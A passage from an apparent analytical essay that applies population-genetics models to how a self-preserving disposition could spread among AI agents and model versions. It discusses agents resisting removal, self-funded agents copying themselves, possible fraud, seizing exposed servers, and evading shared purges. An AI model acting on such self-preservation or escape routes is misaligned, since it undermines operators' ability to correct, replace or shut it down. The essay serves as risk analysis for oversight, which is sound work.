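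A model's use typically rises, peaks and declines. Use peaked after 4.0 years for models released in 2019 and after 2.0 years for those released in 2022. Each later year of release was associated with a 27% shorter time to peak and a 23% shorter lifespan. Once Trišović accounted for release year, a model's size, architecture and openness explained very little of the difference in lifespan.

Part of this trend could come from how models were sampled. The data end in 2025, so a model released in 2022 has a measurable peak only if it peaked within about three years, and Trišović had to leave out models whose use was still rising. When Trišović repeated the analysis with only older models, the effect weakened slightly but did not disappear, so sampling is unlikely to explain the whole trend. Researchers may also stop citing a model once it becomes a standard tool, which would make older models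 look shorter-lived and hide some of the shrinkage.

Shutdown dates show no such steady decline, at least for Anthropic's Sonnet line, whose successive snapshots lasted 508, 495, 371, 365, 397 and 427 days. Their lifespans fell during 2024 and have been a little over a year since then. Researchers may be moving on to new models faster while the old ones stay available for about as long as before.

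The trend toward shorter model lifetimes cannot continue for long. If the lifetime of a model version fell by 23% a year from 557 days, about seven lifetimes would fit into the next five years, compared with three if it stayed at 557 days. After 20 years there would have been about 465 lifetimes, but each version would by then last three days.

### Pretraining generations

Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns from a very large body of text. A new pretraining run starts from random weights, so nothing passes directly from the old weights to the new ones. Data can still pass to the new model, including text that earlier models wrote, and so can the developer's methods and tests.

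Companies rarely announce when they pretrain a new model from scratch. Version numbers are only a rough guide, since a company can pretrain a new model without changing the number, or change the number without pretraining a new model. According to *OpenAI API models* on endoflife.date, a public tracker of software releases, GPT-4 came out in March 2023, GPT-5 in August 2025 and GPT-6 in September 2026. The gaps are 877 and 392 days, an average of about 635. Two gaps are too few to show that generations are speeding up.

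### The time formula at each level

Advantage per lifetime needed to go from one in a million to half the population, if every successor inherits the disposition (illustrative calculations):

| Level | Lifetime | Within 1 year | Within 5 years | Within 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single run | 1 hour | 0.16% | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Agent with memory, short-lived | 5 days | 21% | 3.9% | 1.0% |
| Agent with memory, long-lived | 15 months | Less than one lifetime | Over 1,000% | 137% |
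| Fine-tuned variant | 9 months | Over 1,000% | 720% | 69% |
| Released model version | 557 days | Less than one lifetime | Over 1,000% | 187% |
| Pretraining generation | 635 days | Less than one lifetime | Over 1,000% | 232% |

The last two figures in the 20-year column are above 172%, the most that resistance to removal can provide. In those two cases, even if no carrier were ever retired, a disposition could not spread from one in a million within 20 years unless developers also copied carriers more often.

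At the levels where turnover is fast, a disposition needs only a tiny advantage per turnover to spread, but it dies out if even a small share of successors fail to inherit it. Suppose hourly runs do pass on their state, and carriers have a 1% advantage per run. With perfect inheritance, they reach half the population in 1,388 hours, or 58 days. If just 1% of their successors lose the disposition, its relative growth per run is 1.01 × 0.99, which is slightly less than 1, so it dies out. A disposition with a 187% advantage per model version could survive even if up to 65% of its carriers' successors lost it each time.

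Speed trades off against inheritance because a fresh run costs almost nothing to start, which gives operators little reason to copy an old one. Weights are expensive to produce, so developers reuse them when they can. Pretraining is an exception because it is slow and still discards the old weights. Another is an automated system that breeds prompts, which can be fast and still copy traits faithfully. Such a system, or an operator who regularly clones working agents with their memories, deserves more attention than a typical chatbot service that handles far more conversations.

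One in a million is also an artificial starting point for whole models, since there are so few and some already show self-preserving behaviour in tests. If a tenth of model versions carried the disposition and it had a 10% advantage per version, half of versions would carry it after about 23 periods, or 35 years at 557 days per period.

### Do faster releases add periods or interrupt inheritance?

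The 35-year figure assumes that a model must be retired before its successor takes over. But before GPT-5's shutdown date, OpenAI had already released nine numbered general-purpose versions, from GPT-5 to GPT-6.2, in 467 days, an average of one every 58 days. In August 2026 OpenAI was recommending GPT-5.6 as the replacement for GPT-5, and by November it was recommending GPT-6.1.

Biologists usually measure a generation by the age at which parents reproduce, not the age at which they die. If each AI release inherits from the one before it, the right period is 58 days, and the 23 periods take less than four years. A disposition that starts in one in a million agents could then reach half the population within 20 years with an advantage of about 12% per release. If periods are measured by shutdowns instead, it would need an advantage of 187% per period. The right measure depends on which versions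 descend from which, and companies seldom publish which of their versions share weights.

More frequent releases give the disposition more chances to be lost as well as to spread. With an advantage of 10% and a loss rate of 5%, carriers' odds grow by 4.5% per release while they are rare. That is about 32% a year at OpenAI's pace but only 3% a year with one release every 557 days. If the loss rate is 15%, the odds shrink by about a third each year at the fast pace and by 4% at the slow one. Faster releases therefore speed up both growth and decline, provided the advantage and the loss rate per release stay the same.

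The advantage per release and the loss rate may change when releases come faster. If users take months to grow attached to a model, a shorter interval gives an appealing version less time to win loyalty before the next one arrives, so its advantage per release falls. But a developer in a hurry may make smaller changes and test them less, which would lower the loss rate.

A new pretraining run can undo the gains a disposition made across earlier versions. Suppose that all the versions from GPT-5 to GPT-5.6 inherited weights in sequence, and GPT-6 started afresh. Five steps with a 10% advantage at each would multiply the disposition's odds by 1.61. To be more common in GPT-6 than it was in GPT-5, the disposition would have to keep at least 62% of those odds through the new pretraining run. That could happen only through data, methods or the developer's choice of what to imitate.

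A disposition stored in an agent's files does not face that obstacle. An agent that lasts 15 months and moves to each new OpenAI version would change models about eight times, keeping its memory each time. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model partway through some of their tests and compared the results with runs that kept the original. Memories that the model maintained lost facts after the change, while stores that agents search or manage with tools were almost unaffected. With the second kind of memory, rapid model releases would remove dispositions stored in the weights but leave those in the files largely intact.

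## What does a limit on computing power do to the spread?

A limit on computing power caps the number of agents that can run, but a disposition can still spread among them. The company in the running example has room for only a million agents, and resistant agents make up half of the population after 694 months, because whenever the company removes an agent, a copy of another can take its place. In a growing population, carriers can also spread into places that no agent has used before.

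Population growth shortens the wait modestly at most. In the main example below, if operators replace agents yearly, tripling the population every year cuts the wait from 55 years to 45. If they replace agents weekly, the wait is about 1.1 years with or without growth.

### One type filling unused capacity

The *carrying capacity*, K, is the largest number of agents that the available computing power can run at once. Suppose there is room for a million agents and only one is running. While there is plenty of room, each agent produces copies at a rate b. As the machines fill up, more attempts to copy fail because no place is free. With N agents running, a fraction 1 − N/K of the places is still free, so the number of agents grows at

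dN/dt = bN(1 − N/K)

This is the logistic equation again. The fraction of places in use, N/K, follows the same S-shaped curve as the share p did earlier, with the copying rate b in place of the advantage s.

Without a limit, 20 doublings turn one copy into 1,048,576. With a limit, growth slows as the machines fill, so the number has only just passed half a million in the same time. Reaching 99% of K takes another six to seven times the initial doubling time. If the number doubles daily at first, it grows from one copy to 99% of K in less than four weeks.

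Displacing other agents takes much longer than filling empty machines. A disposition with a 1% advantage per day needs 1,388 days to go from one in a million to half the population, whereas the single agent in empty machines needed about 20. A type that fills unused capacity grows at its full copying rate, but one that competes with other agents gains on them only by the difference between its growth rate and theirs.

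### Two types under one limit

Now suppose the machines hold both carriers and other agents, and operators also remove some. They copy each ordinary agent at a rate b(1 − N/K) and remove it at a rate d. Carriers have a copying advantage, a, and a persistence advantage, e. With C carriers and D other agents,

dC/dt = C[(1 + a)b(1 − N/K) − (1 − e)d]

dD/dt = D[b(1 − N/K) − d]

The expression in each pair of square brackets is the growth rate per agent. The carriers' log odds rise at the difference between the two:

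ab(1 − N/K) + ed

Let g be the growth rate of the whole population. While carriers are rare, this is almost the same as the growth rate of the other agents, so g = b(1 − N/K) − d. Rearranged, b(1 − N/K) = d + g. In other words, operators must copy each agent often enough to make up for removals (d) and to supply the growth (g). Substituting this into the line above gives the rate at which the carriers' log odds rise:

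a(d + g) + ed

K no longer appears in the equation. A fixed limit slows the copying of both types in the same proportion, so it controls the number of agents without favouring either type. If the population has reached the limit and stays constant, g is zero, but the log odds still rise at a rate of (a + e)d.

We can check this against the company in the example. Monthly losses of 10% and 9.1% correspond to steady removal rates of 0.1054 and 0.0954 a month. The company copies both types equally and its population is constant, so a and g are zero and only ed remains. ed is the difference between the two removal rates, 0.00995 a month, which matches the step in log odds found earlier.

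Harris makes a similar distinction in reviewing the standard model of biological evolution. Resource limits may change the absolute size of a population in that model, but the proportions of the types depend only on their fitness and on mutation. The result also doesn't depend on the particular slowing factor, 1 − N/K. A real scheduler might copy agents at full speed until the machines are full and then stop, but the formula is the same as long as the scheduler slows both types equally.

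The spread changes if the limit affects carriers and ordinary agents unequally. Suppose each carrier uses 10% more computing power than an ordinary agent, perhaps because it keeps extra records, and operators allocate computing power instead of places. The same allotment then produces fewer carriers than ordinary agents, and a copying advantage of 5% becomes a disadvantage of about 4.5%. With a persistence advantage of 20% and a constant population, carriers still spread, but their log odds rise at a rate of 0.155d instead of 0.25d.

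Agents also have to draw on the same pool of computing power. If every customer has a fixed quota, removing an agent from one customer's quota makes no room in another's. A disposition could then take over one quota after another only if customers copied agents from each other.

### Growth and displacement

The formula can be split into a part that comes from growth and a part that comes from replacing agents already running:

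ag + (a + e)d

If nobody removes agents and the population doesn't grow, both parts are zero and the disposition doesn't spread, however large a and e are. Being hard to delete gives an agent no advantage until somebody tries to delete agents.

Growth without removal has little effect on the spread. If the number of ordinary agents grows by a factor of G and operators remove none, the ratio of carriers to ordinary agents grows by a factor of G^a, where a is the carriers' copying advantage, however long the growth takes. With a copying advantage of 5%, a tenfold increase in ordinary agents multiplies the ratio by only 1.12. To bring carriers from one in a million to half the population, the number of ordinary agents would have to grow by a factor of 10^120, which is far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Spread through removal and replacement has no such limit, because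 operators can replace the agent in the same place any number of times.

AI computing has grown quickly in recent years, but not by enough to spread a disposition with a small copying advantage very far. According to the research group Epoch AI, total computing capacity from AI chips has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Four years at that pace is a 119-fold increase. If the agent population had grown in proportion, and entirely by copying, the odds of a disposition with a 5% copying advantage would have increased 1.27-fold.

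A shrinking population favours persistence instead. If an owner halves a fleet without making any copies, the copying advantage has no effect. When 50% of ordinary agents survive, 57% of carriers with a 20% persistence advantage do, so the ratio of carriers to ordinary agents rises by 15%.

### Lasting longer or copying faster

The formula multiplies the copying advantage by d + g and the persistence advantage by d alone, so their relative importance depends on how fast the population is growing.

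Suppose operators copy carriers 5% more often and remove them 20% less often, in a system where an agent with plenty of room makes ten copies in an average lifetime (b = 10d). When the machines are almost empty, faster copying adds 0.5d to the rate at which the log odds rise, and longer life adds 0.2d. When the machines are full, faster copying adds only 0.05d, while longer life still adds 0.2d. Longer life therefore matters more, relative to faster copying, in a full system than in an empty one. But a 1% gain in persistence only matches a 1% gain in copying when g is zero, and exceeds it only when the population is shrinking.

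Biologists make a similar distinction between r-selection and K-selection, named after the usual symbols for a population's uncrowded growth rate (r) and its carrying capacity (K). r-selection favours organisms that reproduce quickly while food and space are plentiful, whereas K-selection favours those that compete well in a crowded habitat.

In the model, a population of ordinary agents alone stops growing when copying only just replaces losses, at K(1 − d/b), or 90% of K when b = 10d. Carriers with the advantages above would stop at about 92.4%. At that level of crowding, operators make only 0.76 copies of an ordinary agent for each one they remove, so ordinary agents dwindle while carriers hold steady. When the system is full, the type with the lowest ratio of removal to copying displaces the other in this model, because it can maintain its numbers under the most crowding.

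The same disposition can spread in a population of constant size and decline in a growing one. Suppose carriers last longer (e = 20%) but are slightly harder to copy (a = −10%), and operators replace agents yearly (d = 1). If the population stays constant, the carriers' odds rise by about 10% a year. If it triples every year, their odds fall by about 1% a year, because so many of the places go to agents that are easier to copy.

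With weekly replacement, d is 52 and this reversal does not happen, because a population that triples every year has a growth rate of only ln 3, or about 1.1. Persistence then counts for 98% as much as copying, compared with 48% when replacement is yearly. So even when the industry is growing very fast, conditions for agents that are replaced weekly can resemble those in a crowded habitat.

### From one in a million to half the population

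Suppose a disposition starts in one agent in a million, with a = 5% and e = 20%, and the computing power available to the population triples every year. If operators replace agents yearly, the carriers' log odds rise each year by

0.05 × (1 + 1.1) + 0.20 × 1 = 0.305

They have to rise by 13.816, which takes about 45 years. If operators replace agents weekly, the yearly rise is

0.05 × (52 + 1.1) + 0.20 × 52 = 13.06

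and carriers reach half the population in about 1.1 years. Yearly replacement is a little faster than software projects drop their coding agents, and weekly replacement is close to the turnover of private model servers.

Years from one in a million to half the population, if all successors inherit the disposition (illustrative calculations, a = 5%, e = 20%):

| Growth of the population | Yearly replacement | Monthly replacement | Weekly replacement |
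|---|---|---|---|
| None (g = 0) | 55.3 | 4.6 | 1.06 |
| Threefold a year (g = 1.1) | 45.3 | 4.5 | 1.06 |
| 4.6-fold a year (g = 1.5) | 42.3 | 4.5 | 1.06 |

The formula is exact only while carriers are rare. As carriers become common in a population of constant size, operators remove fewer agents overall and so make fewer copies, which slows the spread slightly. With yearly replacement and no growth, this slowdown adds less than two months to the 55 years.

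The figure of 45 years also depends on impossible growth, since tripling every year for that long would multiply the world's computing power by more than 10^21. If computing power triples every year for five years and then stays level, carriers need about 54 years, only slightly less than with no growth. When turnover is slow, the result for a constant population is therefore the better guide.

All of these results assume full inheritance, which is an especially strong assumption for a growing population because an owner with a new data centre may well fill it with fresh installations. Suppose operators replace removed agents with copies but fill all new capacity with fresh installations, almost none of which carry the disposition. The carriers' log odds then change at a rate of (a + e)d − g. With yearly replacement and threefold growth, the number of carriers rises by 28% a year but their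 odds fall by 57%. With weekly replacement, carriers still spread and reach half the population in about 1.2 years.

Imperfect copying has a similar effect. With yearly replacement and a constant population, the disposition can spread as long as fewer than 24% of copies lose it. If the population triples every year, the limit drops to 14%, because recent copies make up more of the population. Growth therefore speeds the spread of a disposition that is reliably copied, but makes it easier to stop one that is often lost in copying.

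### How many agents can today's computing power run?

The worldwide value of K depends on how much computing power there is and how much each agent needs. Computing power is usually measured in equivalents of the H100, an AI chip made by Nvidia. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* put the cumulative total at more than 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026, based on each chip's peak speed at 8-bit arithmetic. *Largest AI Data Center*, another Epoch AI analysis, gives a figure of 20.2 million for 31 March 2026.

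*Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) estimates how many agents future hardware could run. Li and Bye use projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, to calculate how many chips equivalent to Nvidia's GB300 could be built from 2025 to 2027. They then multiply by the number of agents each chip can run at once. The result is between 33 million and 171 million agents with today's most capable models, according to the summary in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. It is about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, a more efficient model.

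K therefore depends on the model as well as the hardware. The same chips could run 11 to 58 times as many agents on the cheaper model as on the most capable ones. An operator who switched to the cheaper model could raise K by that factor without buying more chips, although the switch might also replace every agent's weights and remove whatever dispositions they held.

These figures allow a rough estimate of how much computing power one agent needs. The world's stock of computing power tripled in 2025, according to Epoch AI, so around 10 million of the 15 million H100-equivalents were new that year. If yearly additions grow 2.5-fold in 2026 and again in 2027, the three years add nearly 100 million. Divided among 33 million to 171 million agents, that is 0.6 to 3 H100-equivalents each. The 20.2 million H100-equivalents of March 2026 could then run between 7 million and 35 million of the most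 capable agents. The true number is probably lower, because older chips are worse at running agents than their raw speed suggests and developers use much of the hardware for training.

Li and Bye count one continuously running session as one agent. But a long-lived agent with a memory may run for an hour a day and spend the rest of the time as files on a disk, using almost no computing power. If every agent did this, and their hours were spread evenly across the day, K places could serve 24 × K agents. The limit applies to the agents running at one time, so a disposition could also spread by getting its carriers more running time, even if the number of stored agents didn't change.

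Counts of agents in actual use are scarce and much smaller than these estimates of capacity. Moltbook, for instance, had only about 54,000 agents with more than minimal activity. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 7 million "digital workers", but it based this figure on a comparison between the number of tokens the company's models process in a day and the number a human worker effectively processes by reading, thinking and writing. That much text could come from a far smaller number of fast agents, or from ordinary chatbot conversations.

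A larger K delays the spread in one way, by allowing a disposition to start out rarer. With weekly replacement and threefold growth, a disposition that starts with a single carrier takes 1.06 years to reach half of a population of a million, 1.45 years for 171 million, and 1.64 years for 1.9 billion. An increase of 0.58 years is modest for a population 1,900 times as large. These times hold only if the single carrier isn't removed before anyone copies it.

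### How fast is the limit rising?

The stock tripled in 2025, which corresponds to g = 1.1, the figure used above. Growth may be slowing slightly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, down from about sixfold in 2023. If these additions keep growing 2.5-fold a year, growth in the total stock will approach the same rate, and g will approach 0.9.

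For agents, the more relevant quantity is how many of them the chips can run. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li finds that this capacity grew 4.6-fold while raw computing power grew 2.6-fold. The higher figure gives g = 1.5. With yearly replacement, this shortens the wait to about 42 years, so the choice between these estimates changes the wait by only a few years.

A single company's population of agents can grow faster than the world's. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025, faster than the industry as a whole. The number of OpenAI's agents may have grown faster or slower than that, depending on how the company divided its hardware between training and use.

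The rate at which operators replace agents matters much more than the construction of new data centres, because chips stay in use for years. Epoch AI looked at five chip designs released since 2017 and found that developers kept using them to train the largest models for a median of 3.9 years after release. Chips may run agents for longer, since older ones can still run smaller models. In 3.9 years, one place on a chip could hold about 200 agents in succession if operators replaced them weekly, but only about four if they replaced them yearly.

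### Who decides which agents get the computing power?

Five companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* notes that even Anthropic and OpenAI mostly rent their capacity from cloud companies. Together with xAI, they used only 20–30% of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

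For an ordinary agent, K is the budget that an owner or customer has set. Harris builds this into a model of AI evolution by defining a program's fitness as the computing power that humans allocate to its descendants. Under that definition, being good at copying itself does not help an agent spread unless someone gives the copies computing power. The two advantages, a and e, can therefore affect the spread only through people's decisions.

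Holding K fixed doesn't stop the spread, because carriers displace other agents even when the system is full. Owners can stop it by filling freed places with fresh installations instead of copies, as in the earlier example.

### Agents that pay for their own computing

An agent might also get computing power without an owner's support. It could find freelance work online, use its earnings to pay for access to a model and, once it had a surplus, pay to run a second agent that had a copy of its memory. No operator would decide how many copies to make, so the limit would be how much computing power such agents could afford.

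That limit is far below the world's total. Li and Bye calculate that if 20% of the computing power in their estimate served paying customers at current prices, it would bring in between $2.6 trillion and $5.3 trillion a year. At those prices, all of it would cost between $13 trillion and $26 trillion a year, so self-supporting agents would have to earn at least $6.5 trillion a year to occupy half. Li and Bye project that the leading developers' revenues will reach roughly $1 trillion a year by the end of 2027 if they keep growing fivefold annually. Even if self-supporting agents earned the same amount and spent it all on computing, they could pay for only 4% to 8% of the capacity.

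Running one agent continuously for a year would cost between $76,000 and $800,000, or about $9 to $92 an hour. This price comes from dividing the revenue among a fifth of the 33 million to 171 million agents, which is between 7 million and 34 million. These are the widest limits that the figures allow. An agent that pays by the hour can stop when it has no work, but it must earn more than the hourly price for each hour it runs, including the hours it spends looking for customers. If all self-supporting agents together earned $1 billion a year, they could keep about 1,200 to 13,000 agents running.

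The same money would pay for more agents if they ran a more efficient model. If prices were proportional to the hardware used, $1 billion would pay for roughly 70,000 to 150,000 agents running DeepSeek V4 Pro. According to Epoch AI's summary, the cost of a given level of performance has also fallen by about 47% a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year, so the same income could support many more agents within a year or two. But customers can buy the cheaper model too, and they have little reason to pay an independent agent much more than the model costs. The agent's income per task would probably fall along with its expenses, unless it had some other advantage, such as a good reputation or a willingness to commit fraud.

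Agents could also take over hardware that belongs to someone else. Xu and colleagues studied one kind of poorly guarded hardware, exposed Ollama servers, and their figures imply that between about 5,000 and 31,000 addresses were active on an average day. Many of these would be personal machines too small to run a highly capable model, and an exposed server doesn't necessarily let a visitor install anything. Other poorly guarded machines exist, but to rival the main population, agents would need access to as much hardware as the largest cloud companies have, and the owners of that hardware would have every reason to notice.

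Within such limits, the number of self-supporting agents could still rise fast. Going from one agent to 31,000 takes about 15 doublings, and an agent running on unused capacity would not have to displace another. Growth would then slow as the agents ran out of money or machines. By the lower estimate, the hardware of March 2026 could run 7 million agents, and 31,000 is less than half a percent of that. But all of them would carry the disposition, because an agent without an owner would not last long if it did nothing to keep itself running.

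## How do chance and shared failures change the result?

The time formula treats growth as certain, but a single carrier with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of founding a line that lasts. Otherwise the disposition disappears, usually within a few periods. Having many carriers removes most of this risk if they survive or fail independently, but a thousand carriers may be hardly safer than one if a single decision can delete them all.

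### Why most favoured lines die out

Suppose a company replaces every agent each period, and carriers leave 1.01 successors on average. If the actual number varies by chance according to a Poisson distribution, the usual pattern for counts of independent events, then e^(−1.01), or 36%, of new lines end in their first period because the carrier leaves no successors. Raising the carriers' advantage from 1% to 10% only reduces this to 33%.

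The statistician R. A. Fisher worked out this kind of calculation in 1922. While carriers are rare, they barely compete with one another, so each line can be treated as a branching process, in which every member independently leaves a random number of successors. Charlesworth (2022), in *Fisher’s historic 1922 paper On the dominance ratio*, reports Fisher's result that a line with no advantage has a 2% chance of lasting 100 generations, and that the lines that last have about 50 members on average.

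In 1927 J. B. S. Haldane found the chance that a favoured line survives indefinitely. Call it S. A line dies out only if the lines of all its founder's successors die out, which for a Poisson distribution means

1 − S = e^(−(1 + s)S)

When s is small, taking logarithms gives S + S²/2 ≈ (1 + s)S, so S is about 2s. This rule, Haldane's, overstates the chance when the advantage is large. At s = 10% it gives 20%, but the exact answer is 17.6%. At s = 100% it gives an impossible 200%, but the exact answer is 80%. *Establishment and equilibrium levels of deleterious mutations in large populations* simulated a population of 250,000, with 200,000 runs for each advantage. The results follow Haldane's rule for small advantages and fall below it for larger ones.

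With a 1% advantage, a single carrier's line dies out with a probability of about 0.98. The lines of 100 independent carriers all die out with probability 0.98^100, so at least one survives in about 87% of cases. A trait that starts at one in a million is therefore more likely to survive in a larger population, which has more carriers at that share.

Chance that a disposition starting at one in a million survives, with a 1% advantage (illustrative calculations):

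| Population | Carriers at the start | Chance that at least one line survives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 1 | 2% |
| 10 million | 10 | 18% |
| 100 million | 100 | 87% |
| 1 billion | 1,000 | Over 99.999% |

A line that survives usually had a lucky start, so it spreads faster than the time formula implies. Averaged over all cases, one carrier becomes 1.01^t carriers after t periods. But 98% of cases end with no carriers, so the surviving 2% must average about 50 times that number. A surviving line therefore typically reaches half of a population of a million in roughly 1,000 periods instead of 1,388.

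Early loss is also weak protection if new carriers keep appearing. If one appears each month and each has a 2% chance of avoiding early loss, the first successful line starts after about 50 months on average, which is short compared with the hundreds of months it then needs to spread.

### How the chance depends on copying

Haldane's 2% assumes that the number of successors per agent has a variance of about 1. *Haldane's formula in Cannings models* gives a more general rule, which divides 2s by this variance. In the running example's company, nine out of ten agents stay in place each month, so the variance is only about 0.2. A single resistant agent therefore has about a 9% chance of founding a lasting line, although its advantage is still 1% a month.

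The Moran process, a model in which one agent at a time copies itself over another, gives the same answer. Pecho, Tkadlec and Nowak (2026), in *The evolutionary advantage of replacers in the Moran process*, give the chance as 1 − 1/r in a large population, where r is the carriers' reproductive rate relative to the others'. The company's two removal rates differ by a factor of 1.104, which gives 9.4% when used as r.

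Uneven copying lowers the chance that a new carrier's disposition will spread. If a company picks 1% of its agents each period and replaces the whole population with 100 copies of each, the variance in the number of copies per agent is about 100. A carrier with a 1% advantage then has a 0.02% chance of spreading its disposition, because the company will probably never pick it.

Pecho and colleagues also study "replacers", which never displace their own kind. An AI agent would be a replacer if it chose which other agents to replace and always spared those that shared its disposition. A lone replacer gets no immediate benefit from this because there are no others to spare. But in a population of a million, a lone replacer with no other advantage has about a 0.08% chance of taking over, 800 times that of an ordinary neutral type. In a population of just 20 replacers, a single newcomer that reproduces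 at the same rate has about a one in 90 million chance of taking over, compared with one in 20 normally. Chance can therefore easily eliminate such a disposition at the start, but is very unlikely to do so after it has spread.

### Kimura's formula

*Fixation* means that a type takes over the whole population. Kimura (1962), in *On the Probability of Fixation of Mutant Genes in a Population*, derived its probability for any starting share. For types that copy themselves without mating, the formula is

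u(p) = [1 − e^(−2Nsp)] / [1 − e^(−2Ns)]

where N is the population size and p the starting share. It assumes that N is large, that shares change only slightly each generation, and that the next generation depends only on the present one. In this simple version s is also constant.

Np is the number of carriers. When 2Ns is large, the denominator is almost 1, so 100 carriers with a 1% advantage have an 86% chance of taking over, close to the figure above. When s is zero, the formula reduces to u = p, so a disposition that doesn't affect survival and starts in one agent out of a million has a one-in-a-million chance of taking over.

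A disposition that operators select against can also take over a small population. In a group of 100 agents, a single carrier with a 1% disadvantage has a 0.3% chance of its disposition spreading to every agent. In a group of 1,000, the chance is about 4 in 100 billion. A company that copies agents only within small teams could therefore find some teams made up entirely of carriers, even though its checks work on average.

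### How many independent agents are there?

Chance may affect a million agents as strongly as it would a much smaller population. The *effective population size*, Ne, is the size of an idealised population in which chance changes each disposition's share as fast as it does in the real one. Sewall Wright introduced the idea in 1931 and, according to *The Importance of Effective Population Size in Conservation and Biodiversity Monitoring*, already expected unequal numbers of offspring to make Ne far smaller than the actual number of parents.

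*Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* (Deffner, Kandler and Fogarty, 2022) extends the idea to traits that people learn from one another. In a population of constant size N, the effective size Ne is (N − 1) divided by the variance in the number of successors each individual has. If everyone copies from R randomly chosen role models, Ne equals R, so it is 1 when there is only one role model.

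Suppose a company rebuilds its fleet of a million agents every period from ten of them. A lone carrier has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being among the ten, but if it is, about 100,000 agents, or 10% of the fleet, carry the disposition in the next period. From there, Kimura's formula with Ne = 10 gives the disposition a 10.9% chance of spreading to the whole fleet if carriers have a 1% advantage and a 10% chance if they have none, so the outcome depends almost entirely on luck.

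Deffner and colleagues stress that each trait has its own effective population size (Ne), because people pass on different traits in different ways. The same should hold for a fleet of agents that share one set of weights but keep separate memories. Ne would be 1 for a disposition in the weights if the company always installs a single new set, but it could be in the thousands for a disposition in the memory files.

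### When one decision removes every copy

Agents can also be removed together, regardless of which ones the company copies. Suppose 1,000 carriers all run on one model version, and there is a 90% chance that the developer withdraws it before the disposition reaches another version. The disposition has a 10% chance of surviving, and adding 9,000 copies on the same version would not raise it. If the 1,000 carriers were divided equally among ten versions, each with an independent 90% chance of withdrawal, the disposition would have about a 65% chance of surviving.

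How far do copies of one model really act as one? The nearest measurement concerns mistakes, not removal. Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, had ten copies of a small Llama model bet on the answers to factual questions. The correlation between two copies' errors, ρ, was 0.70. They used a standard formula for the number of independent forecasters that N correlated ones are worth:

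N / [1 + (N − 1)ρ]

Ten copies were equivalent to about 1.4 independent forecasters. A thousand copies would also be equivalent to about 1.4, because the formula levels off at 1/ρ. In tests with 5 to 40 copies, the measured equivalent stayed between 1.41 and 1.48. Across different model families, the correlation, ρ, fell to 0.40, so ten agents were equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters.

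Direct preference optimisation, the training method that often strengthened traits in the experiments by Roe and colleagues, also made errors more alike, raising their correlation from 0.56 to 0.80 in one eight-billion-parameter model. Using models from several providers does not fully solve this problem. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) cites evidence that models from different providers pick the same wrong answers more often than chance predicts. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) uses a mathematical model to show that when agents in a market share errors, those errors don't average out however many agents join.

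Removals could be more or less correlated than errors. The correlation is 1 when a developer withdraws a version that nobody else can run. It may be close to zero when thousands of customers each decide separately whether to keep an agent. Different versions can also be removed at the same time, as when OpenAI sets the same shutdown date for several of them.

### Why the average logarithm decides

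Shared losses change the growth rate as well as the chance of early loss. Suppose the carriers' numbers grow by 10% in most periods, while the number of other agents stays constant. But in one period out of 20, on average, the operator finds a flaw that all carriers share and deletes 90% of them. The average growth factor is

0.95 × 1.10 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 1.05

This looks like healthy growth of 5% per period, yet the carriers are dying out. Growth multiplies from one period to the next, so the long-run result depends on the average logarithm of the factor:

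0.95 × ln(1.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.10) ≈ −0.025

In a typical run of 20 periods, the number of carriers grows by 10% in nineteen periods and falls by 90% in one, which leaves 61% of the original number. After 100 periods, about 9% remain.

The average of 1.05 is taken over many possible histories. After 100 periods, the expected number of carriers is 131 times the starting number, but more than 60% of that expectation comes from the 0.6% of histories in which no purge happens. Any single population has only one history, which probably includes at least one purge.

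If the same losses struck carriers independently, with about 5% of them having a bad period at any given time, the losses would average out within each period. Carriers would then actually grow by 5% per period and, starting from one in a million, reach half the population in 283 periods. A disaster that hit all agents equally would not change the ratio of carriers to other agents. The 5% growth turns into decline only when failures hit carriers all at once and harder than they hit other agents.

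Biologists use the *geometric mean*, the number whose logarithm is this average, to describe growth in a changing environment. Autzen and Okasha (2022), in *On geometric mean fitness*, trace the idea to work by Lewontin and Cohen and by Gillespie. The geometric mean in the example above is about 0.976, and a value below 1 leads to eventual extinction.

Populations with the same geometric mean growth factor can differ in how long they survive. In *Geometric‐Mean Fitness Does Not Correspond to Long‐Term Survival Probability*, Okabe, Yoshimura and Ito (2025) simulated populations that started with 100 individuals and had a geometric mean of 0.95. The more variable the growth, the more populations survived 100 generations. In another simulation, the growth factor was 0.76 in a third of generations and 1.16 in the rest, for a geometric mean slightly above 1. About 75% of populations survived 100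 generations. An illustrative branching-process calculation gives over 99% if each founder's line had instead gone through its own independent sequence of good and bad generations.

Kimura reached a similar threshold by letting the advantage s vary at random. Even in a large population, a type favoured on average can be lost if its mean advantage is less than half the variance of that advantage. Half the variance is roughly how much fluctuations lower the average logarithm of the type's relative growth factor. In his example, the mean is a tenth of the variance, and a type that starts at 1% of the population has about a 3% chance of taking over.

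The carriers that gain 10% in ordinary periods break even with one purge every 25 periods. They die out with one every 20 and spread with one every 30. Nobody knows how often purges happen in real deployments. Lo and Zhao's model depends on a similar number, the probability of a shared failure, and they say there is no suitable record of past failures to estimate it from.

### How long does selection take under shared shocks?

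Shared failures also lengthen the wait for a disposition that does spread. Let z be the starting ratio of a rare type to a common one, and let Δ be the difference between their average log growth per generation. By the lower limit from Lo and Zhao mentioned earlier, the rare type's expected time to overtake the common one is at least

ln(1/z) / Δ

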